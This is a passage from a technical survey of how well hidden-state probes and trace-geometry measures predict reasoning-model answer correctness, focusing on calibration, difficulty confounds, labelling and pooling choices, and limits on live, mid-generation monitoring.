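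Calibration got worse sooner than ranking did. The MATH probe still ranked AIME answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its ECE rose to 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. One likely reason is that only 35% of the model's intermediate answers in the AIME training data were right, compared with 77% for MATH. A controller that kept its MATH threshold would accept too many wrong answers on harder problems.

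Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a similar pattern for factual questions. They trained a linear probe on trivia questions, using the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. With Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE was 0.015 on new questions from the same dataset and between 0.014 and 0.078 on three other sets of factual questions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 on the trivia questions and at least 0.43 on the other sets. On MATH-500, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

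The AUROC of Sun and colleagues' correctness predictor fell further, from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K without the prescribed step format, which is the most worrying result because only the format differs. The step-number probes kept best-layer accuracies above 0.8 in all these settings. Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness predictors need calibrating for each domain, and the GSM8K result suggests that they may need it for each format too.

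### Length and the visible text

Length is a serious alternative explanation for the results of the geometric measures, but less so for those of the best probes. Sun and colleagues' balanced resampling is good evidence for this. On GSM8K, Kirin also found that length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687, and length together with the model's confidence in its tokens reached 0.731. Adding hidden states raised this to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.112).

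A more demanding test compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe at the 4B scale had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.73 after controls. A text-only baseline reached 0.78, which should be compared with the uncontrolled 0.81, so the probe was ahead by about 0.035. Adding the probe's score to the text baseline improved the AUROC by 0.037, and the results at the 8B scale were almost the same. The hidden states contained some information that this baseline missed, but most of what the probe could predict was also predictable from the text.

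### Memorized problems

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that the models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* may have seen the benchmark problems during training. MATH was public before those models were trained, so a probe may partly detect that the model is reciting a familiar solution. Such a probe would fail on new problems, where a monitor is most useful.

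The AIME results partly address this, because the test problems came from the 2025 contest, held shortly after DeepSeek released the R1-Distill models. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still scored above 0.9, but that figure is imprecise because the test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

Nwadike and colleagues avoided contamination by training a model from scratch. It has 3 million parameters and solves a version of the Countdown numbers game, in which the player combines some of six given numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each operation and a BACK marker whenever it abandons an attempt. No target number appears in both the training and the test data. The model solves about 71% of its problems, so there are also many failures to learn from.

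Linear probes predicted the model's final success above chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The result was similar on traces with at most eight BACK markers, so unusually long searches do not explain it. The experiment shows that a correctness signal can exist without memorized benchmark answers. It does not measure how much memorization adds to the results on MATH, and findings from a tiny model that plays one game may not hold for large models. Adding the probe directions back into the model did not reliably improve its answers.

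### Traces that never finish

Reasoning models sometimes run out of tokens before they answer. If researchers drop these traces, they lose some of the cases that a live monitor most needs to catch, such as a model repeating the same reasoning. Counting the traces as wrong means a probe can succeed simply by detecting that a trace will be long.

Nwadike and colleagues criticize *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* for excluding traces that did not finish within 10,000 tokens. In their own run of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of the traces exceeded that limit. Their result is a fair warning about AIME, but it does not apply directly to the probe results, because the paper used the 10,000-token limit in a test of early stopping on MATH. For the probe data, the limit was 30,000 tokens, and 29 of the same model's 30 AIME 2025 traces finished within it.

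The criticism applies more to the logic puzzles. The researchers sampled up to 1,000 training puzzles and discarded unfinished traces, which left only 762 for the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its probe was trained without roughly a quarter of the traces, which were presumably among the longest.

Kirin had the opposite problem. In an early GSM8K experiment that limited the model to 224 tokens, about 60% of its answers were marked correct. In a rerun with a 448-token limit, 94% of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions cut off by the limit, so the labels partly reflected length. This also weakens Kirin's GSM8K result on length, which came from the 224-token experiment.

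### Difficulty and comparisons within one question

Difficulty is the most serious rival explanation for a probe's success. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why with a short formula that splits the AUROC in two. In each right–wrong pair, the two attempts answer either the same question or different ones. If λ is the fraction of pairs from the same question, then:

pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between questions)

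Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in four of five attempts and a hard question correctly in one of five. A score that reflects only difficulty gives 0.8 to every attempt at the easy question and 0.2 to every attempt at the hard one. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt. In 8 of them, both attempts are at the same question, so their scores tie and the pair counts as half. The score ranks 16 of the other 17 correctly. The pooled AUROC is therefore (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80, although the score cannot distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

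Sun and colleagues generated one trace per question, so λ is zero and their AUROC cannot show whether the probe distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same question. The probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* were tested on several answers per problem, but this hardly helps. The MATH test set for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had 3,380 intermediate answers from 491 problems, about seven per problem. If every problem had seven answers, each would have at most 12 right–wrong pairs, for a total of about 6,000 of the roughly 2 million overall. The AUROC of 0.84 would barely change if the probe performed at chance within every problem.

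Bulut tested how much this matters on public collections of traces. Across 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, a difficulty estimate that didn't use the trace reached an AUROC of 0.873, as high as that of most published probes. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that uses the start of a trace. Its AUROC at the fourth token was 0.849 pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems, which is about chance.

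Hidden states can still contain information about a particular attempt, as Kirin found in logic puzzles. The probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded any attempt that had already stated an answer by then. Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.681 for a baseline that used the model's token confidence and six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it requires. Using both gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain just included zero. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, however, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline.

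| Test | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut, rebuilt probe, 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Kirin, logic puzzles, 48 tokens | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Kirin, same puzzles, related model, 32 tokens | 0.653 | 0.57 |
| Kirin, GSM8K, 96 tokens | 0.632 | 0.53 |

The last two within-question results are consistent with chance, so the positive finding rests on one model and one kind of puzzle. Kirin also found a fairly simple explanation for it. In 78% of the 237 available pairs, the wrong attempt committed to an answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it seems mainly to detect attempts about to rush to a wrong answer. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did as well, ranking 75% of the 73 test pairs correctly.

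Reading the hidden state after the reasoning is complete also gives a modest within-question signal on factual questions. Xi and colleagues' probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a smaller Ministral model. These figures were 0.07 to 0.24 below its pooled AUROC, depending on the dataset. Counting how often each answer appeared among the samples worked at least as well. Xi and colleagues conclude that their probe mainly identifies which questions the model can answer.

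For a live decision, the within-question figure matters most because the controller is always dealing with one question. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed, and q the chance that the current attempt will succeed, given the probe's reading. Discarding the current attempt makes sense only if q is clearly lower than p, since the model has already generated part of it. A probe that detects only the question's difficulty gives q = p for every attempt, so it never gives the controller a reason to restart.

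A fixed threshold can make things worse. In the example above, every attempt at the hard question scores 0.2, so a controller that discards everything below 0.5 would also discard the one attempt in five that would have succeeded.

Stopping early requires a similar comparison between the model's current answer and the one it would reach if it continued. A probe that detects only difficulty would stop at the first answer to an easy question and let the model continue on a hard one. This could save many tokens with little loss of accuracy, because first answers to easy questions are usually right. Token savings are therefore weak evidence that a probe can recognize a wrong answer.

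## Why does a measurement that works on finished traces weaken during generation?

A score that separates right from wrong traces once they are complete can still be of little use halfway through. Commonly, this is because the score may depend on text the model has not written yet, its training labels may come from the ending, its readings may be far apart, it may combine tokens in a way that hides changes, or researchers may have tuned it on complete traces. Better design can fix or reduce each of these problems, but it cannot remove the deeper limit that the outcome itself may still be open partway through a trace.

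### Reference points in the future

The toy trace used earlier has four blocks, with the vectors (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (−1,0). After three blocks, both moves and the overall displacement point right, so Aligned Change is +1.0, its maximum. When the fourth block arrives, the displacement points left and Aligned Change drops to the −0.33 calculated earlier. The first three vectors haven't changed, but the reference direction has, because it always runs to the last block. Net Change also depends on the last block and falls from 0.67 to 0.25. Cumulative Change rises from 2 to 5, but only because the new move is added to the previous total.

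This is why Vilas and colleagues leave Aligned Change out when they score partial traces. For Net Change, they treat the most recent block as the final one. Doing the same for Aligned Change would make it usable during generation, but it would then measure whether the path has been steady so far, whereas their evidence concerns whether the path led towards its endpoint. In the toy trace, this version gives a perfect score just before the path reverses.

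Positions expressed as a share of the trace have the same defect. One of the curve summaries that Chrabąszcz and colleagues use is the position of the first token at which the probe's reading exceeds 0.8, divided by the total number of tokens. If that token is number 300 in a 6,000-token trace, the value computed on the finished trace is 0.05, which is very early. A monitor that computes the same summary at token 300 gets 300/300 = 1, which is the very end.

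In one of their main results, classifiers came close to their best performance at predicting mathematical errors with only the first 5% of the reasoning, while predictions of harmful responses kept improving as more text came in. When they counted tokens instead of percentages, harmfulness prediction stopped improving after roughly 1,000 tokens, but error prediction was still improving at 4,000. They explain that their mathematics traces vary sixfold in length, so the same number of tokens covers very different fractions of different traces. A live monitor can only count tokens, so the token-based result is the relevant one.

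Other measures require more than one piece of information that is unavailable during generation. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) defines the Ratio of the First Correct Step as the index of the step where the correct answer first appears, divided by the total number of steps. In one example, the model reaches the correct answer after 500 tokens and then writes 452 more. The ratio is useful for showing how much of a trace was unnecessary, but computing it requires both the trace's final length and the correct answer.

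*Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the correct answer along a trace and looks for a "probability jump", the position where the average over the next four steps most exceeds the average over the previous four. A monitor that had the correct answer could compute the increase at each position by waiting four steps, but it couldn't identify the largest increase until the trace ended, because a larger one might follow. The paper also finds that "wait" tends to introduce a real attempt at revision before the jump and only a re-check after it. During generation, it would often be unclear which kind of "wait" the model had just written.

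Most of this comes from how the measure is designed. Researchers can recompute it on prefixes, count positions in tokens and accept a small delay. They can then test whether the new version still predicts anything.

### Labels from the ending

To train a probe, researchers need to label the hidden states it learns from. The easiest method is to label every token with its trace's final result. But a trace that ends in a wrong answer usually contains sound steps too, and this method labels those steps as wrong.

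Nwadike and colleagues compare this label with another in their numbers game. *Final-answer correctness* records whether the trace ended in a correct expression. *Reachability* records whether the target can still be reached from the current numbers without going back. Here is a smaller game, with the inputs 2, 3 and 7 and the target 13, in which a model fails:

| Point in the trace | Numbers left | Target reachable? | Final answer right? |
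|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 7 | yes | no |
| After 3 + 7 = 10 | 2, 10 | no | no |
| After going back | 2, 3, 7 | yes | no |
| After 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 7 | no | no |

The right-hand column marks even the starting position as wrong. If the model had finished with 2 × 3 = 6 and 6 + 7 = 13, that column would be "yes" in every row, including the dead end at 2 and 10, where the reachability column would still be "no".

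Probes trained on the two labels learn different things. Nwadike and colleagues built a direction for each label from differences between average hidden states, and compared the directions at the same token positions. Even in the parts of the model where the directions agreed best, the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

Reachability is a better label for a live monitor, but it is hard to obtain. When the target is 425 and the numbers 3, 10, 10 and 50 remain, the move 6 × 75 = 450 leaves the target reachable, because 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. Nwadike and colleagues, however, give this as an example of a move into a dead end. A program can check reachability in such cases by trying all the remaining moves, but no equivalent search exists for a proof or a medical question written in ordinary prose.

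A strong model can instead judge each step. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 label every sentence of several thousand traces for whether it introduces something incorrect or unsupported, and for whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong as a whole. For the DeepSeek reasoning model, 48% of the final answers were wrong, but only 14% of the sentences introduced an error, and the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong at only 28% of them. Copying the final result onto every sentence would have marked roughly 48% of sentences as wrong, assuming that failed traces were about as long as the others. These labels still contain some hindsight, because Lu and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer to guide the annotation and removed traces whose labels did not fit the outcome.

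Labels for whether the model has settled on an answer can also depend on how the trace ends. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) collects a trial answer after each step of a completed trace and finds the last point at which the answer changes. If the trial answers are 12, 14, 12, 14 and 14, that point is the fourth answer. The second answer is also 14, but it counts as unsettled because it comes before the last change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer now from whether its answer stays correct at every later checkpoint. During generation, a monitor can test the first by asking for a trial answer, but it can only estimate the second.

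### Gaps between readings

During generation, a controller can use only the blocks that are already complete. With blocks of 500 tokens, the first movement between blocks is available at token 1,000. If the model makes a mistake at token 1,020, the block containing it is not complete until token 1,500, and the mistake is then averaged with hundreds of ordinary tokens. Vilas and colleagues also tried cutting the trace at line breaks, but kept the fixed length because segment sizes varied too much between models.

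Measurements taken at particular words have a different weakness, because the model may never write those words. Sun and colleagues read the hidden state just before each "Step" marker, which their prompt required. When they dropped that requirement, the model still wrote "Step 1:" and so on in 64.5% of its answers to GSM8K questions. In the other 35.5% it used paragraphs, lines, numbered lists or a single block of text, so a monitor that relied on step markers would have produced no readings. Sun and colleagues had to look for other boundaries in those answers, such as the ends of sentences.

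*TERMINATOR* (2026), a method for ending reasoning early, trains a classifier to decide at each token whether to stop. It takes a majority vote over a window of ten tokens, so it can react within about ten tokens of the answer's appearance, while a method that reads whole paragraphs must wait for each one to end.

Frequent readings are noisy. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave their probe only the latest token, its output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A controller with a threshold of 0.5 would keep switching between decisions. So the gaps between readings are mostly a design choice, but closing them requires another way to combine readings over several tokens.

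### What averages and maximums hide

Suppose a probe gives a score of 1 to tokens 901 to 910, which contain an error, and 0 to all the others. The model then corrects the error. The table shows the results of four common ways of combining the scores, at the end of the error and 90 tokens later. The recursive filter, from *AERIC*, adds 0.3 times the new score to 0.7 times the previous result.

| Method | At token 910 | At token 1,000 |
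|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens so far | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest score so far | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the last ten tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Recursive filter | 0.97 | 0.00 |

An average over all tokens is a poor way to detect a new error because it becomes less responsive as the trace grows. Lu and colleagues tested this with a probe for new errors. Replacing the average over the whole prefix with one over the current sentence, weighted towards its later tokens, raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88 for a Llama model, from 0.81 to 0.87 for a Qwen model and from 0.90 to 0.93 for the DeepSeek model. When the probe instead predicted whether the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong, the whole-prefix average was within about 0.01 of their own method for all three models.

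This explains how average pooling can look harmless in a post-hoc test. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that it nearly matched the maximum at predicting harmful responses from finished traces, but they describe the running average as increasingly unresponsive over time.

The highest score so far has the opposite fault, because it can never fall. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a maximum to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in what users send to Google's Gemini models. A maximum suits that task because such a request may be a few lines in a very long document, where an average would dilute it, and later harmless text does not cancel it. In a reasoning trace, however, the model can correct its mistakes, and a score that cannot fall will still indicate an error after the model has fixed it.

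Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the running maximum of each dimension of a vector before computing the score. Some dimensions have negative weights, so the score can fall. Suppose one dimension responds to errors (weight +1) and another to corrections (weight −1). An error gives the values 0.9 and 0.1, for a score of 0.8. A correction then gives 0.1 and 0.7, so the maximums become 0.9 and 0.7 and the score falls to 0.2. If the model then makes a second error with the same values as the first, neither the maximums nor the score changes. The probe can therefore register a recovery but may miss the next error.

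Windows and recursive filters avoid both faults and need almost no memory. Kramár and colleagues also tested a recursive filter that weighted the new score and the old result equally, although they then took its highest value over the whole input. No filter can determine how quickly old scores should lose influence. With the weights in the table, a token's influence halves about every two tokens, so the filter's output would soon drop to zero even if the model left the error uncorrected and based everything afterwards on it.

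Lu and colleagues handle this with two scores, one for the current sentence and one for the state of the reasoning as a whole. They train the overall score to rise when the sentence score does, but allow it to fall later. In one of their example traces, the sentence score drops soon after the model corrects itself, while the overall score comes down only after several more correct sentences. A controller that used the overall score would therefore treat the trace as faulty for some time after the repair, while one that used the sentence score would stop doing so after any single good sentence. Some delay is unavoidable, since it takes more text to tell a lasting recovery from a brief one.

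### Settings tuned on complete traces

Cumulative Change is the clearest example of how a threshold calibrated on finished traces can fail during generation. Low values go with right answers, so the rule that Vilas and colleagues calibrated accepts an attempt if its value is below the threshold. But the value starts at zero and only grows, so during generation the rule would accept every attempt at the start. With a threshold of 3, the toy trace passes after three blocks, with a value of 2, and fails after the fourth, with a value of 5. To choose among attempts after 2,000 tokens, Vilas and colleagues instead train a separate classifier on the values at that point.

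A fixed threshold can also fail for a probe whose readings do not grow with length. Lu and colleagues split the traces of Llama-3.1-8B into thirds and tested their sentence-level probes on each. The probes were better at ranking incorrect sentences above correct ones early in the trace (AUROC about 0.89) than late (about 0.82). With a threshold of 0.5, however, they caught only 31 to 34% of the early errors, compared with more than 80% of the late ones. About three in four alarms were correct in each third. Lu and colleagues suggest that errors are rarer early on and leave weaker evidence. A lower threshold for early sentences would catch more of the errors but also raise more false alarms.

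The choice of layer and direction raises similar problems. The last-step probe of Sun and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.87 at its best layer and averaged 0.83 across all layers, but the layer that works best at the end of a trace may not work best at the start. Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by having the probe learn a weight for each one, but it learns those weights from complete solutions in a template.

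Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize well to long ones. The same shift occurs within a single reasoning trace, as the monitor's context grows from a few hundred tokens to perhaps tens of thousands. Kramár and colleagues also report that training directly on long inputs required more than ten times the training resources to reach similar results.

Training and calibrating the monitor on prefixes of many lengths addresses this, and giving it the token count as an input may also help. Thresholds may still need recalibrating for each kind of problem, as the MATH probe's threshold did on AIME.

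### Forecasting and detecting

A detector reports a fact about the text so far, such as whether the last sentence contains an error or whether the target is still reachable. That fact is already fixed, so a perfect detector could always be right. A probe that predicts at token 500 whether the final answer will be correct is making a forecast. The answer depends on thousands of tokens the model has not yet sampled, and because sampling is random, the same prefix can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

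Let π be the chance that a continuation from a given prefix ends in a right answer. If π is 0.7, the best forecast for that prefix is "right", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy at a prefix is the larger of π and 1 − π. A better probe or more training data cannot beat this limit, because the hidden states determine the probabilities of the next tokens but not which tokens will be sampled.

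AUROC has a ceiling too. Suppose that at token 500 half of all prefixes have π = 0.8 and the rest have π = 0.4, and a probe reads these values perfectly. Two thirds of the traces that succeed come from the first group, and three quarters of those that fail come from the second. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed trace, the probe ranks them correctly with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.50. Another 0.42 of pairs are ties, because both traces come from the same group, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.71, the highest any probe could reach. If all attempts at one problem still have the same π, the ceiling within that problem is 0.5. This may be why Bulut's rebuilt probe was at chance within problems at the fourth token, when the attempts had hardly begun to differ.

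The ceiling applies only when the model samples its tokens at random. Sun and colleagues used deterministic generation, in which the model always takes the most likely token, so the prompt alone fixed the outcome. Their early features still had an average AUROC of only about 0.63. Because the outcome was already fixed, the gap reflects how much a linear probe can extract from the first steps.

Researchers can estimate how open an outcome is by restarting the model many times from the same prefix. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) does this at every eighth sentence boundary of a completed trace and counts how many continuations reach that trace's final answer. Counting the continuations that reach the correct answer instead would estimate π. This takes far too much compute for a live monitor, but it would show how close a probe comes to the best possible performance. The estimate is rough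 with only a few continuations, since four out of four will be correct 24% of the time when π = 0.7.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested how often further reasoning loses a correct answer. It took 379 traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and continued each one four times from the first checkpoint where the model could already answer correctly. All four continuations kept the correct answer in 348 traces, exactly one lost it in 18, and at least two lost it in 13. Overall, between 2.9% and 4.6% of the continuations lost the answer, so a forecaster that always predicted success from these checkpoints would have been right at least 95% of the time.

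Later text can still change an answer. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the model appears to notice a mistake and names a wrong answer. When asked immediately afterwards, the model gave the correct answer in only 32% of cases and the inserted wrong answer in 64%. Without such a sentence, the model rarely loses a correct answer, but no measurement taken before the insertion could have predicted the change.

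A forecaster can predict whether a model will solve a problem even when the model cannot yet give the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers cut the reasoning off after its first step and asked for the answer. The model gave the right one in under 4% of the problems that it eventually solved. On an easy problem, though, a model may have no answer after one step and still be almost certain to find it.

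The ceiling on accuracy rises, on average, as the trace goes on. Suppose π is 0.6 now and will be either 0.9 or 0.3 after the next paragraph, with equal chances. The best accuracy now is 0.6, and after the paragraph it will be 0.9 or 0.7, an average of 0.8. The average never falls because each new token can only add information, and the ceiling reaches 1 when the answer is complete. Even a perfect forecaster's AUROC would therefore climb along the trace, so a low early value is not by itself evidence of a poor probe. A low early value does limit what a controller can do with the reading. If π is 0.6, a second attempt may be sensible, but there may be no mistake to correct. A detected error gives the controller something specific to repair, although the model may be about to repair it anyway.

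## How early in a trace does the signal appear?

Researchers have tried to predict from unfinished traces which answer the model will give and whether that answer will be right. On easy questions, a probe can often predict the model's eventual answer before the reasoning starts. Signs that the answer will be right are weaker at that point and get stronger as the trace goes on. The early signs may only reflect how hard the question is.

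### Signs that the answer will be right

Vilas and colleagues recomputed Net Change and Cumulative Change every 500 tokens on unfinished traces. The AUROC passed 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens and generally kept rising. Early in the trace, Net Change did better on the science questions and AIME, while Cumulative Change did clearly better on the travelling-salesman problems. A controller would therefore need to identify the type of problem before choosing a signal.

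A score taken at 4,000 tokens is not always early, because a typical trace in the dataset with the shortest outputs would be about four fifths complete by then. But early scores avoid one weakness of full-trace scores. At 4,000 tokens, Cumulative Change sums seven moves for every trace still running, so it can't simply measure the trace's length.

Sun and colleagues found a larger gap between early and late features. The change in hidden state over the first step predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.63, averaged over layers, compared with 0.83 for features from the end of the reasoning. Combining the states before Steps 1 and 2 gave 0.61, and adding the state before Step 3 raised this to 0.63. When the prompt left the format open, the model's answers with numbered steps averaged 4.6 steps, so prediction had barely improved almost halfway through a typical solution.

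The distances between these states follow the same pattern. Over the first step, the top layer's vector moved 170.1 on average in correct solutions and 169.8 in incorrect ones. Over the second-to-last step, the distances were 79.9 and 75.7, and over the last step they were 115.0 and 101.6. The two groups seem to separate somewhere in the middle of the solution, which leaves little time for a warning in problems this short.

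Furuya and Tanimura computed StALT on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each trace's tokens. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged here over the three Qwen3 models.

| Dataset | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MATH-500 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
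| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Scores improve with more of the trace, but the first quarter already provides roughly 70 to 85% of the full trace's advantage over guessing. For gpt-oss-20b, first-quarter scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, so there was little to detect early on. The signal comes mainly from the reasoning rather than the final response. On MATH-500, StALT averaged 0.74 for the Qwen3 models when computed on the reasoning alone and 0.58 on the response alone. This helps a monitor, which has to act before the response exists.

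A live monitor could not reproduce the early columns exactly, because the first quarter's endpoint depends on the trace's final length. If the movement per token changes early in a trace, its average over the first quarter will depend partly on final length, and final length predicts correctness about as well as StALT does on these models.

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to progress on the problem itself. They used logic puzzles in which a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules, and represented each proof as a graph whose edges link each statement to the statements it supports. They trained linear probes to predict how deep a statement lies in the proof, how far apart two statements are, and whether an edge joins them. They then rebuilt the graph from these predictions and scored its edges against the true ones.

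In Qwen3-14B, traces that ended in right and wrong answers began with similar scores, but the score then kept rising in the right ones and stayed fairly flat in the wrong ones. In a smaller Qwen3 model with long reasoning, the score rose well before the model could give correct answers. Zhong and colleagues measured the score by cutting the trace at various points and appending each statement of the true proof, or by finding where the model had mentioned those statements. Both methods require the proof in advance, so researchers can use them for diagnosis but not as a real-time signal.

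### Signs of which answer the model will give

A probe can predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, much earlier. Cox and colleagues applied their probe to the last token before the reasoning and predicted which of two answers the model would choose. The table averages their results over five models and shows how much reasoning improved accuracy on each task.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | AUROC for the final answer, before reasoning |
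|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 9.4 | 0.91 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 9.7 | 0.75 |

Cox and colleagues suggest that the figure for logic puzzles is low because models work out those answers during the reasoning. This fits the differences between tasks, but not the differences between models on the logic puzzles. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, more than any other model, yet its answers were the easiest to predict in advance (0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict (0.69). Gemma 2 2B may often have been guessing, since its accuracy on these two-choice questions was only 62%, and a probe cannot predict a guess that depends on random sampling.

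In a second test, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in cases the model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed the answer at most 20% of the time. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, at 52%. All five models had ordinary instruction training but no training in long reasoning. On the one reasoning model they tried, they report only some success in reading the answer in advance.

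*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* covers longer traces, with a trial answer taken after every sentence. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, which suggests that the other 68% were settled before the reasoning began. But results differ widely between tasks. The table gives unsmoothed figures. The first four rows are for Qwen3-4B, and the last three come from a follow-up on harder benchmarks.

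| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Reasoning tokens after the last change, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 65% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19% | 43% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 39% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% | 46% |
| AIME 2026 | 27% | 16% |

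Choosing a tool seems to need no reasoning, whereas four in five mathematics answers changed at least once during reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the mathematics. On AIME, the last change usually came late, with only 16% of the reasoning left. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that 32 to 67% of the reasoning comes after the last change on the three hard benchmarks, but those figures ignore answers that last only a few sentences. This smoothing is reasonable because trial answers often come and go quickly. On the mathematics problems, it reduced the number of changes in Qwen3-4B's answer from 7.2 to 1.6 per trace.

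Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final choice from an unfinished trace: their attention-weighted probe, a forced answer, and another language model that read only the text. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the text-only model caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together.

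To quantify this, they measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace and subtracted the text reader's slope from the probe's. A difference of zero means that the two improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in that model.

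Which questions are easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using the same MMLU-Redux questions. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy stayed flat and then rose late. For the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, it was high almost immediately. Newer and stronger models may therefore settle on an answer early for questions that DeepSeek-R1 had to work through, including some in GPQA Diamond.

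A probe can also be confident in one answer early in a trace and later switch to another. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered each option. At step 38, the model noticed the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Such reversals are probably uncommon on easy questions. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe started with at least 90% confidence in one answer and never fell below that level.

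The wording of a trace doesn't reliably show when these changes happen. Boppana and colleagues found that the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization in 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces and 2.0% in consistently confident ones, so such steps tend to accompany real uncertainty. But with DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe, whereas with gpt-oss-120b the text tended to change first. The pattern also depended heavily on how large a shift the researchers required and how many steps they allowed between the shift and the change in the text.

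### Why a settled answer need not be a right one

These results are compatible because a model can settle on an answer early without its hidden states showing whether that answer is right. On the anachronism questions, for example, Cox and colleagues predicted Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers with an AUROC of 0.988 before the model began reasoning, but only 67% of those answers were right. The probe predicted the wrong answers almost as well as the right ones. To predict correctness from the predicted answer, a monitor would also need to know the right answer, which it doesn't during live use.

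Humanity's Last Exam is a more extreme example. The model's answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, but its accuracy was only 5.2%. Even if all the correct answers came from those traces, the model must have held the same wrong answer from start to finish on at least 34% of questions.

This also affects how to interpret a probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues found that their probe was well calibrated, but they had trained it to predict the model's final choice, so a reading of 95% means the model is unlikely to change its answer. If the model is right on 70% of the questions where it settles early, such an answer still has about a 70% chance of being right. High confidence often accompanies a correct answer on easy questions, because the model usually gets them right, but it may not on harder ones.

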